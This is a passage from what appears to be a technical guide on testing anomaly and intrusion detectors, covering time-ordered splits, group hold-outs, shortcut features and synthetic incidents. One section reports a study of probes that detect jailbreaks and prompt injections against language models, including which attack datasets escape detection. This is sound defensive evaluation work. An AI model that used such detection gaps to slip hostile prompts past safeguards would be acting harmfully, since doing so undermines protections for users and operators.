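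Testing at a single cut-off date can mislead. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared two detectors at seven cut-off points in one stream of network traffic, and one detector led at three of them and the other at four. When attacks come in separate campaigns, the data can be split between campaigns. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for industrial control systems. It trains on the first campaign and tests on the second, then trains on both and tests on the third.

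Timestamped data also exist for attacks on language models. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) covers ten months of harmless prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

### TESSERACT

The best-known demonstration of what time order can do to published results comes from Android malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on the following two years. Their software, also called TESSERACT, enforces three constraints:

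- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the malicious and benign apps must come from the same span of time. The same should hold for training.
- The share of malware in the test must match its estimated share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The second constraint guards against the classifier learning a proxy. If the benign apps are newer than the malicious ones, the classifier can separate them by whether they use recently introduced Android functions.

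The table shows F1 for two detectors. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in how an app's functions call each other. The share of malware is the same in training and testing.

| Share of malware | Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Cross-validation | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% | Time order | 0.94 | 0.96 |
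| 10% | Cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | Time order | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in cross-validation on data that was 86% malware. Such a high share of malware can produce a high F1 even in a time-ordered test. When 90% of apps are malicious, a detector that flags every app has an F1 of 0.95, so scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are not evidence of skill.

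At the realistic share, the main problem was low recall. Over the two years, DREBIN averaged a monthly recall of 0.48 and precision of 0.75, while MaMaDroid averaged a recall of 0.20 and precision of 0.77. Most alerts were correct, so an operator who checked only the alerts would have had little reason to suspect that the detectors were missing so much malware.

Part of MaMaDroid's drop in performance came from where it drew the line between malicious and benign apps. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained it with equal numbers of each, a ratio they chose using only data from 2014, and left the test data unchanged. Its average recall rose to 0.60 and its F1 to 0.53, but false positives also rose, from 274 to 4,160.

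Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps and tested on four later years instead of two. DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.85 in cross-validation to 0.47 in time order. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same kind of features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36. They also tested the effect of taking benign and malicious apps from different periods. This had raised DREBIN's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the original study, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 on the larger dataset. A proxy based on an app's age can evidently raise or lower a score, presumably depending on whether age is related to malware in the same way in the test data as in the training data.

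Even the time-ordered scores may be too high. The constraints apply to the dates of the apps but not of their labels. Pendlebury and colleagues chose apps old enough for the virus scanners' verdicts to have settled, which they say takes about a year. This makes the test labels more reliable, but someone training a detector at the end of 2014 would not yet have had settled verdicts for recent apps. The researchers also excluded apps that only one to three scanners had flagged, which are probably harder to classify.

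### Area under time

To compare detectors over a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time, or AUT. Divide the test period into N equal slots and let f_k be the detector's F1, or another measure, in slot k. Then

AUT = [ (f_1 + f_2)/2 + (f_2 + f_3)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2 ] / (N − 1).

AUT is the area under the line that joins the N scores, divided by the length of the whole test period. A detector with a perfect score in every time slot has an AUT of 1. If the F1 scores in four slots are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. These add up to 2.10, and dividing by the 3 intervals between slots gives an AUT of 0.70.

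A detector whose F1 rose from 0.5 to 0.9 through the same values would also have an AUT of 0.70, so reports should always give the scores for each period alongside the AUT. AUT also depends on how long the test runs. Over 24 months, DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, but DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. A team that can replace its detector every quarter might therefore prefer DREBIN, despite its lower AUT.

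The ranking of these two detectors has also varied across studies. DeepDrebin led in the original study, but DREBIN led over the four years that Kan and colleagues tested. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls this dependence on the chosen dates "temporal luck" and averages AUT over several splits. DREBIN averaged 0.72 (standard deviation 0.06) and DeepDrebin 0.70 (standard deviation 0.10). This difference is much smaller than the variation between splits, so average F1 gives little reason to prefer either, though DREBIN's results varied less.

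### Failures of jobs and disks

Time order matters even when no attacker is trying to evade the detector. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) used two public datasets from IT operations. The first covers 29 days of computing jobs on a Google cluster, and the detectors had to predict from a job's first five minutes whether it would fail. The second contains a year of daily readings from hard disks at Backblaze, a storage company, and the detectors used one week of readings to predict whether a disk would develop new sector errors (unreadable areas) in the next week.

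With 70% of the data used for training, the average AUC was 0.98 for jobs and 0.99 for disks on random splits, but 0.94 and 0.91 on splits in time order. Although the AUC for jobs fell by only 0.04, the counts that Lyu and colleagues report for a random forest imply that its recall on jobs fell from 74% to 55%. Its false positive rate also fell slightly, from 0.85% to 0.71%, so a lower threshold would have recovered some of that recall.

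A lower score is not necessarily a more accurate one. To check which split gave the better forecast, Lyu and colleagues set aside the second half of each dataset to stand for the future. They divided the first half into training and validation data, either at random or in time order, and compared each detector's validation score with its score on the second half. For a random forest on the disk data, the results were:

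| How they divided the first half | AUC on validation data | AUC on the second half |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.986 | 0.923 |
| In time order | 0.934 | 0.927 |

Both detectors did about equally well on the later data, but the random split had overestimated the AUC by 0.063, compared with 0.007 for the time-ordered split. Across the other models, time-ordered validation scores often still differed from later scores, though generally by less than random-split scores did. These differences remained because conditions kept changing. For example, the monthly rate of disk failures fell from 0.19% to 0.02% within the year.

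The amount of training data doesn't explain why detectors do better on random splits than on splits in time order. Lyu and colleagues retrained a detector before every prediction on all the data available by then, which was on average about half the dataset. A random forest trained on a random half, which included data from after the events it was tested on, still had a higher AUC on both datasets they used.

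### Later network attacks

Zaro repeated part of his network experiment in time order. Within normal traffic and within each attack family, he drew training data from the earliest 70% of flows and test data from the latest 30%. The table gives recall at thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%. The last two columns show average recall on families withheld from training.

| Detector | Known families, random split | Known families, time order | Withheld families, random split | Withheld families, time order |
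|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% | 18.2% |

Time order lowered recall on known families by less than 4 points, while withholding a family in the time-ordered tests lowered recall by 30 to 78 points. These results don't show that time is unimportant in network security, because the recordings cover only five days and Zaro divided each family separately. Every family in the test therefore appeared in training, and the training data could include attacks that took place after some of the test attacks. His test measures how much each family changed during the recordings, but it leaves out changes in the mix of attacks and the appearance of new families, both of which happen over time.

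### Taking a fall in recall apart

A test with one cut-off date for all events includes those changes but combines them in a single figure. To separate them, the builder needs to know each incident's type.

Suppose that before the cut-off, three kinds of incident made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the total, and the detector's recall on them was 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40. Overall recall was

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85.

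After the cut-off, the same three kinds make up 20%, 20% and 30% of incidents. The remaining 30% belong to a novel kind, on which recall is 0.10:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.50.

Overall recall has fallen by 0.35, although recall on each known kind of incident is unchanged. Recall across all the known kinds is now 0.47 / 0.70 = 0.67. The change in their mix therefore accounts for the fall from 0.85 to 0.67, and the novel kind accounts for the rest, from 0.67 to 0.50.

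Known kinds can also change form. Suppose the detector's recall on the first kind had dropped from 0.95 to 0.75 as well, which would bring overall recall down to 0.46. In the first section's notation (shares w among known kinds, recalls r, primes for later values, and a share ε of novel incidents with recall q), the fall has three parts:

| Cause | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of known kinds | Σ w_k r_k − Σ w′_k r_k | 0.18 |
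| Known kinds changed form | Σ w′_k r_k − Σ w′_k r′_k | 0.06 |
| Novel kinds appeared | ε (Σ w′_k r′_k − q) | 0.15 |
| Total | | 0.39 |

The exact amounts depend on the order of the calculation, because the causes interact. A change in the first kind matters less once that kind has become rare.

Each cause calls for a different response, but retraining on a schedule treats all three alike. If the mix has moved towards a kind the detector always handled badly, the weakness was visible in the old data, and the team can work on that kind directly. If a known kind has changed form, the detector needs recent examples of it. If most of the fall comes from novel kinds, more examples of the old ones may do little, and the team might give more of its alert budget to a model of normal events.

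Changes in features may be concentrated in a few classes. *LAMDA* (2025) followed ten common families of Android malware from 2013 to 2025 and measured how similar each family's features were from one year to the next. Most families changed little, but one, umpay, changed sharply at one point, which an average over all ten would have hidden.

Breaking recall down by kind of incident has practical difficulties. Analysts may name a new kind only months after its first incident. They can use the later name in the analysis, as long as it plays no part in training. Whether an incident counts as novel also depends on how finely the analysts divide the kinds, so they should settle the categories before looking at the detector's results. Some kinds will have too few incidents in the test period for a reliable estimate of recall.

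### Changes that have not happened yet

A time-ordered test can only include shifts that occurred during the recorded period. The disk detector in the earlier example relied on the log format of one old server hall. If the records end before the company replaced those disks, the detector will pass at every cut-off date, because the proxy held throughout. Adding more cut-off dates doesn't help much, because the tests all use the same history and their periods often overlap.

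A proxy can also come from how the data was recorded. In one dataset used by *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, each class has its own recording. Any difference between the recordings separates the classes as well in the later part of the data as in the earlier part, and the paper acknowledges that none of its time-ordered tests removes this problem.

A detector may score well on an attack campaign because conditions differed throughout the campaign, even if it does not respond to the attacks themselves. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* suggests a partial check, which compares the detector's score on the real attack schedule with its scores on randomised schedules. If many random schedules fit the alerts as well as the real one does, the score is not evidence that the detector can identify when an attack is taking place.

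Testing in time order also cannot reproduce how attackers will respond to the detector, whatever the cut-off date. The attackers in the records had no reason to evade a detector that did not yet exist, but some will change their methods because of it once it is in use.

Some future changes are known in advance. An operations team usually has a list of planned hardware replacements, software upgrades and new sites, and can compare it with what changed during the test period. If the company plans to move to a new log format next spring and the format never changed in the records, even a very good time-ordered result is no evidence of how well the detector will work after the move.

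## Holding out whole kinds and sources of incidents

In a group hold-out, the builder keeps every event of one kind or from one source out of training, then tests the detector on those events. If another company already uses the log format that the builder's company plans to adopt, the builder can test the detector on that company's records to see how well it works on the new format.

### Kinds, source datasets and sites

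A builder can hold out a kind of incident, a whole source dataset, or a site such as one hospital or data centre. The choice determines what changes between training and testing.

| Left out of training | What usually changes | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of incident | The cause or method | Data collection, labelling rules, normal events |
| A source dataset | Data collection, format, labelling rules, often the kinds of incident | Little |
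| A site | Equipment, workload, people | Monitoring tools, labelling rules, most kinds of incident |

Holding out one kind of incident will not reveal a proxy that all kinds share. In the network dataset where certain time-to-live values mark attacks, port scans left out of training could still have those values, and a detector could catch them without having learned anything about port scans. Holding out a whole dataset can expose such a proxy, but datasets differ in so many other ways that the cause of a failure is harder to identify.

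What to hold out depends on what the builder wants to claim. A vendor that sells a detector to new hospitals should hold out whole hospitals, while a security team that expects new attack methods on its own network should hold out whole kinds of attack. If both the site and the kind of incident will be new, the builder should hold out both at once.

### Running the test

1. Define the groups before looking at any results, and write down the rule that assigns events to them. Treat groups with a common origin as one group.
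2. Remove near-duplicates that appear in more than one group. A malicious program with a new file name is still the same program, whichever collection it comes from.
3. Train without one group. Leave it out of every step that learns from data, including the scaling of features and the choice of settings.
4. Set the threshold on normal events from the remaining groups, using events that the detector did not train on.
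5. Test on the group left out, and repeat the procedure for every other group.
6. Report the result for each group and point out the worst one, alongside the mean.

Holding out a kind of incident doesn't hold out any normal events, so the builder has to split the normal events separately, for example by machine, to measure the false positive rate.

A mistake in the third step can make the result meaningless. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector that had to tell familiar types of scanned document from a supposedly unfamiliar type, memos. Its AUC was 0.326, far below chance. The documents used to train the underlying model and define what was normal had included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained everything, the AUC was 0.911. With a classifier, the same mistake would usually raise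 the score, because the classifier would have trained on labelled examples of the "unseen" incidents.

The worst group matters because a proxy that is harmless in one group can cause severe errors in another. Li (2026) proves this in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* for a linear classifier with two inputs, a symptom and a proxy. With enough data, the classifier follows the proxy alone whenever the proxy matches the label more often in training than the symptom does. In Li's numerical example, the symptom matches the label 77.5% of the time in every group, and the proxy matches it 90% of the time in training. The table shows two groups left out of training.

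| How often the proxy is right in the held-out group | Error of the trained classifier | Error using the symptom alone |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 35% | 65% | 22.5% |

A builder who tested only the group in the top row would conclude that the proxy was useful. The mean error of 40% doesn't match the error for either group and, with so few groups, is a poor estimate of the error for a new group.

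### Seventeen groups of prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security firm Zenity applied group hold-out to probes that detect malicious prompts. Such prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, such as an email. Fomin combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two datasets used the same password-guarding task, so Fomin merged them for the test, leaving 17 groups.

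The main probe was a logistic regression on activations from the last layer of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Probes on three other language models had AUCs above 0.99 in cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 on held-out datasets. Across the four models, the AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on held-out datasets than in cross-validation.

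A smaller training set does not explain the gap, because leaving out even the largest dataset removes about 14% of the prompts, while each round of five-fold cross-validation removes 20%. However, the held-out AUC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. If some probes give higher scores overall than others, the combined AUC can fall even when each probe ranks its own test prompts well.

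Results for individual datasets avoid this difficulty. The table shows the share of prompts that the Llama probe flagged in each single-class dataset, at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
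| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 17.4% |
| 10k Prompts | Harmless prompts of many kinds | 7.6% |
| SoftAge | Harmless prompts | 4.9% |
| OpenOrca | Harmless instructions | 2.0% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 0.4% |

Recall ranged from 43% to 99%, and the false positive rate from 0.4% to 17%. Recall on AdvBench and HarmBench differed by 48 points, even though both contain harmful requests. The results also depended heavily on the language model. A probe on Llama caught nearly all the InjecAgent attacks, but one on Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, caught none.

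When one dataset is left out of training, the remaining datasets often contain the same kind of attack. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. Accuracy on the other categories fell by less than 4 points when Fomin left out all their datasets at once. The audit found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. When one dataset was left out, copies of its prompts in other datasets stayed in training, so false positive rates on prompts absent from training may be higher than those in the table.

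### Whether the source reveals the label

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset is often enough to label a prompt. Based on the dataset sizes and malicious shares that Fomin lists, a detector that used only the dataset each prompt came from could label about 90% of prompts correctly and reach an AUC of about 0.97. A detector could therefore achieve most of the apparent success in cross-validation without learning anything about attacks.

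Fomin tested whether the activations could be used to identify a prompt's source by training a second classifier to predict which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right for 89.1% of prompts using the same activations as the main probe, and for 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

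A builder can run this dataset-identity test on any detector's features. Like a simple baseline, it shows only what the detector could rely on. Collections of emails and collections of general questions will be easy to tell apart no matter how carefully someone assembled them. The danger is greatest when the detector can recognise the source and the share of incidents differs a lot between sources.

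Using only datasets that contain both classes reduces the danger but may not remove it. In five such datasets, held-out accuracy still averaged 12.5 points below cross-validation accuracy. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in the attacks or in how people labelled them.

### The retention score

Fomin also looked for individual features that depend on one dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention score is

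r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i.

A score near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. The following invented example has three datasets.

| Feature | Weight with all | Without A | Without B | Without C | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Email header | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
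| Role-play | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.40 |

The email header counts strongly towards an alert only because of dataset B, which might contain many malicious emails. Role-play counts towards an alert when all three datasets are included, but against an alert when dataset C is held out. Fomin sets negative retention scores to 0.

Of the 50 sparse features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 scored 0.5 or less. Fomin calls these shortcuts. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so simply comparing the two classes would not have made them look suspicious. The count depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, 14% of the 50 features would be shortcuts, and with a cut-off of 0.7, 56% would be.

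Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a proxy. A real symptom that appears in only one dataset, such as a malicious instruction in a software tool's output, will lose weight when that dataset is missing. Weight can also move between two features that usually occur together. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts caused the gap. The score is more useful for choosing which features to inspect and edit than which to delete.

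### Training for stability across sources

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to eliminating the gap. Adversarial training, which trains a second network to identify the source dataset and the detector to learn features that make this difficult, raised held-out accuracy by 0.4 points, but the results varied widely between datasets and training runs. Giving small datasets more weight, balancing the attack categories and balancing the classes either made no difference or lowered accuracy by up to 1 point. Deleting the shortcut features from a Gemma probe gave the largest gain, 0.7 points.

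Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, with accuracy rising by 21 points on LLMail and falling by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify the dataset evidently also carry information about attacks. Fomin did not search exhaustively for good settings, so a better version of one of these remedies might still help.

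In IT operations, training for stability has had some success. Jacob and Diao (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains*, studied data-processing applications in different domains, each a combination of memory, number of workers and input rate. A long processing delay may be normal under heavy input but a sign of trouble under light input. The delay per record is more likely to stay the same across domains as long as the application works properly.

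Their method, DIVAD, trains on mostly normal data and learns two descriptions of each event. It works in three steps:

1. One network produces a description z_d that should reveal the domain, and another produces a description z_y that should be independent of it.
2. During training, a third network must reconstruct the event from both descriptions. A classifier learns to name the domain from z_d, and a penalty pushes z_y towards a single distribution that is the same for all domains.
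3. In use, the detector ignores z_d. The anomaly score is −log p(z_y), which is high when the stable description is improbable for a normal event.

DIVAD reached an F1 of 0.79, against 0.66 for TranAD, the best of 13 existing methods. On a second dataset, Jacob and Diao held out each of 12 servers in turn. DIVAD's best result was higher than TranAD's on 11 servers, but its median result across settings was higher on only 7. The F1 figures use whichever threshold worked best on the test data. An operator with a new server can't choose settings or thresholds by their results on future incidents, so the medians are a better guide than the best results, though still optimistic.

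The method also assumes that incidents affect the stable description. If the detector has learned to treat memory use as a property of the domain, it may miss a fault that changes only memory use.

The difference between the two studies may come from how their sources relate to the labels. Jacob and Diao had normal events from every training domain and did not train on incident labels, so the domain could not become a proxy for an incident. In the prompt data, most sources had only one label, so removing signs of the source also removed much of what predicted the label. A builder who wants to train for stability should therefore first collect both normal events and incidents from as many sources as possible.

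### Results from network intrusion detection

Network intrusion detectors have repeatedly performed much worse when tested on a different dataset. *Cross-Dataset Temporal and Semantic Generalization of Intrusion Detection Models* tested five models on four datasets collected between 2017 and 2024. Within a dataset, the models had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for each class) between 0.84 and 0.96. On later datasets, it was about 0.20 to 0.27 lower. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one on industrial networks where performance dropped by up to 30 points and another where four nearly perfect classifiers did no better than chance. *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kılıç and Şengül, 2026) still describes the problem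 as mostly unresolved.

Some of the loss can come from the test itself. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained three models on one dataset and tested them on another, in both directions. All three did very poorly, including the random forest that had done best within each dataset. But the two datasets had only seven features in common, so the models had much less information in the cross-dataset test. A builder can measure the effect of losing those features by repeating the test within each dataset using only the seven shared ones. Any further loss on the other dataset must then come from differences between the datasets.

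### When the held-out source has different labelling rules

A detector can also look worse than it is because the held-out source defines incidents differently. One dataset might label as malicious every role-play prompt that tries to override a model's rules, while another labels only those that also ask for something harmful. A detector that learned either rule perfectly would still appear to make errors on the other dataset. Different definitions of sepsis similarly changed a detector's AUC.

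The most direct check is to relabel events from the held-out source using the training definition. Suppose the source contains 200 labelled incidents and the detector flags 120 of them, a recall of 60%. Reviewers who see neither the score nor the original label decide that 40 of the 200 would not count as incidents under the training definition. The detector had flagged 4 of those 40, so its recall on the remaining incidents is 116 out of 160, or 72.5%. If recall within the training sources was 95%, the gap between training and held-out recall shrinks from 35 to 22.5 points. The reviewers also need to check a sample of the source's events labelled normal, because some may count as incidents under that definition.

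A builder can also train a detector on the source and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy when the source is held out. Fomin's probe was 80.2% accurate on the Deepset dataset's official test prompts after training on other Deepset prompts, and 77.7% accurate with Deepset left out. Most of its errors on Deepset probably reflect difficult prompts or inconsistent labels, although the test set held only 116 prompts. On the Jayavibhav dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the dataset was left out. That loss could come from new kinds of attack or from a labelling rule that the probe can learn only from that dataset, so relabelling would still be worthwhile.

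Finally, the detector may rank events correctly but need a different threshold. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across Fomin's held-out datasets. Using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 8 points on Deepset but by less than 1 point on Jayavibhav. The builder needs some labelled events from the new source to find a better threshold, so anyone who has to use the detector without them is left with the loss at the original one.

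Testing on held-out sources can also make a detector look better than it is. If the same program generated the attacks in several datasets, holding out one of them tests very little. A language model may also have seen a public dataset during its own training, before anyone trained a probe on its activations.

### When the held-out class isn't anomalous

Researchers who lack real incidents sometimes substitute an ordinary class. For example, they train a model to treat photographs of nine kinds of object as normal, then test whether it flags photographs of a tenth. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) show in *Testing the Test* that this test can be ill-posed, because the tenth kind is not necessarily more unusual than the other nine.

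Suppose three classes of event have the values −3, 0 and 3 on a single feature, and a detector scores each event by its distance from the average normal event.

| Class treated as anomalous | Average of normal events | Score of normal events | Score of held-out events | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The detector's AUC falls from 1 to 0 when a different class is left out. Reversing the score would fix the second case but break the first, and an operator does not know which kind of anomaly will come next. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest normal event would work on this small example, but not on one where the classes overlap.

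Ascárate and colleagues measured overlap by finding the k nearest neighbours of each image and calculating the share that belong to a different class. The average over all images is the neighbourhood leakage. It is 0 if every image has neighbours only from its own class and about 0.9 if ten equally large classes are completely mixed. They then treated each of the ten classes in three image datasets as the anomaly and tested three detectors, one of which measures distances to nearby normal images. The table shows how often the AUC fell below 0.5.

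| Dataset | Features | Neighbourhood leakage | AUC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Autoencoder | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Autoencoder | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette (varied objects) | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette (varied objects) | Autoencoder | 0.84 | 50% |

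Leakage distinguishes the clothing images from the other two datasets, but doesn't explain why results on clothing were so much worse with the autoencoder's features. The experiments used fairly simple detectors and features, and better features might separate the classes. Leakage also misses other faults in a test. Balachandran found that it detected classes mistakenly left in the training data no better than chance, because those classes formed their own clusters and had few neighbours from other classes.

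Holding out real incidents is a sounder test than holding out a class of images. A low AUC for photographs of cats among other animals may only mean that cats are not unusual, but an outage is an incident whether or not its features look unusual. If a held-out kind of outage overlaps with normal events, a low AUC therefore shows a weakness in the features or the detector.

### Why repeated use wears the test out

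A held-out group stops being a fair test once the builder uses its results to improve the detector. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that all have a true recall of 70%, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured recall will be about 79%. Versions tested on the same events usually have related errors, which reduces the exaggeration. But the team may also learn what the held-out incidents look like and design features to catch them.

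*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) measured how using test labels to help choose settings affects the scores of 12 detectors of anomalous graphs. In a check on three datasets, scores were about 5 points higher (out of 100) with test labels than when only normal validation data guided the choice.

Fomin's comparison of language models has a similar weakness. Held-out accuracy with Llama ranged from 72% to 82%, depending on the layer and prompt position the activations came from. Fomin used the final layer for the main Llama results, but chose the layers for the other three models by accuracy on the held-out datasets. The held-out AUCs for those three models may be slightly too high, which would make the true gaps larger than reported.

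A nested hold-out avoids this problem. To test on dataset A, the builder chooses the settings by holding out each of the other datasets in turn, with A absent throughout. The builder then trains a detector with those settings on all the datasets except A and tests it on A. With 17 datasets, this requires 136 detectors for each candidate setting, one for every pair of datasets left out, plus 17 in total for the final tests. This is practical for a logistic regression but often takes too much compute for a large neural network.

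A less demanding option is to set aside one or two groups until the detector is finished and use the others for development. If the team then changes the detector because of the result on a held-out group, that group becomes part of development and the team needs a new one for testing. New kinds of incident recorded after the team has fixed the detector and its threshold are especially useful as test groups, because nobody could have used them to choose the settings.

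## Testing on injected and synthetic incidents

Recorded incidents are few and cover only what has already happened, and a team may wait years for new kinds to test its detector on. Testers therefore also create incidents, for example by filling a disk on purpose or attacking a network they own. They then know the cause and starting time of each incident, and they can repeat it under different conditions. They can also test how the detector handles planned changes before they happen, such as a move to a new log format.

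Testers can use injected and synthetic incidents to measure how well a detector catches a particular kind of incident, but not to predict how common that kind will be. Average recall on these tests therefore depends on the mix of incidents the testers chose.

### Four methods

Fault injection tools stop a process, delay network packets or use up memory while a system serves real or simulated users. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,152 injections into Train-Ticket, an open-source imitation of a railway booking site made up of 50 small services. Users would not have noticed 84.4% of them. Nearly all attempts to overload the processor or memory failed, because mild overloads had no effect and the operating system shut down the processes that caused severe ones. Other faults were in code that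 no request reached. If a tester counted every injection as an incident, a detector that flagged exactly the problems users would notice would have a measured recall of only 16%.

**Replaying attacks in a test network.** Testers launch known attacks at machines they control and record them together with ordinary traffic. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes an early example. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a network that imitated a small government site, launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and evaluated detectors from eight participating sites. Testers can also insert artificial attacks into a recording of real traffic. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (2019) presents a tool that measures the recorded traffic and then adjusts the attacks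 to match it.

A tester can generate synthetic anomalies by editing the data rather than the system, for instance by erasing a screw from a photograph. This takes little effort, and the same defect can appear against many backgrounds. But a real missing screw might also let a panel hang loose, which the edited photograph would not show.

Some tests need no incidents. The tester alters normal conditions, for example by darkening photographs of good products or doubling the load on a healthy server, and checks whether false alarms rise at the existing threshold.

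| Method | What a good result establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | The detector catches these faults in this system under this load | Other causes, systems and loads |
| Attack replay | The detector catches these attacks against this background traffic | Attackers who adapt, and other networks |
| Synthetic anomalies | The detector responds to a specified change in the data | Whether real incidents change the data in that way |
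| Altered normal conditions | These changes alone do not cause false alarms | Recall under the same changes |

### Proxies that come from the test

The procedure that makes an incident also leaves traces, and a detector can learn those instead of the symptoms.

One such trace is a regular start time. Fang and colleagues restarted the whole system for each injection, let it warm up for four minutes, then recorded four minutes of normal operation and four minutes with the fault. Every fault therefore began about eight minutes after a restart. A detector trained on these recordings could perfectly separate the normal period from the faulty one using any feature that grows steadily after a restart, such as the total number of log lines. This does not undermine the benchmark's own purpose, which is to find the service that caused a known failure. A scoring rule can also depend on such a schedule.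 *FC-ADL* (2025) treats everything after a detector's first alarm as abnormal, which suits a recording with one fault that lasts to the end, but a deployed detector must also recognise when an incident is over.

The tool may also leave a signature. The one Fang and colleagues used overloads a processor by starting an extra process, so a detector that sees the process list could learn that process's name. In the 1999 recordings, the signature was the packets' time-to-live. According to KDnuggets (2007), it was 126 or 253 in every malicious packet and 127 or 254 in almost every harmless one, a difference that one extra hop would produce. The University of New South Wales dataset of 2015 also had a time-to-live proxy, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists labelling errors and a lack of diversity among its other problems.

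Normal activity can also reveal the incident. It may stop when the attack starts, as it apparently did in the recording on which a packet counter outperformed Kitsune, or it may be too regular throughout. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server and warned that such regularities could make false alarms artificially rare. When they mixed real traffic into the simulation, the five detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

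These problems also appear in datasets newer than the 1999 data. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) compared the normal traffic in three newer synthetic datasets with traffic from two real networks, and concluded that good results on synthetic data do not guarantee good results in practice. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven widely cited synthetic datasets by hand, which they say researchers rarely do, and found design flaws in all seven.

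### Two controls

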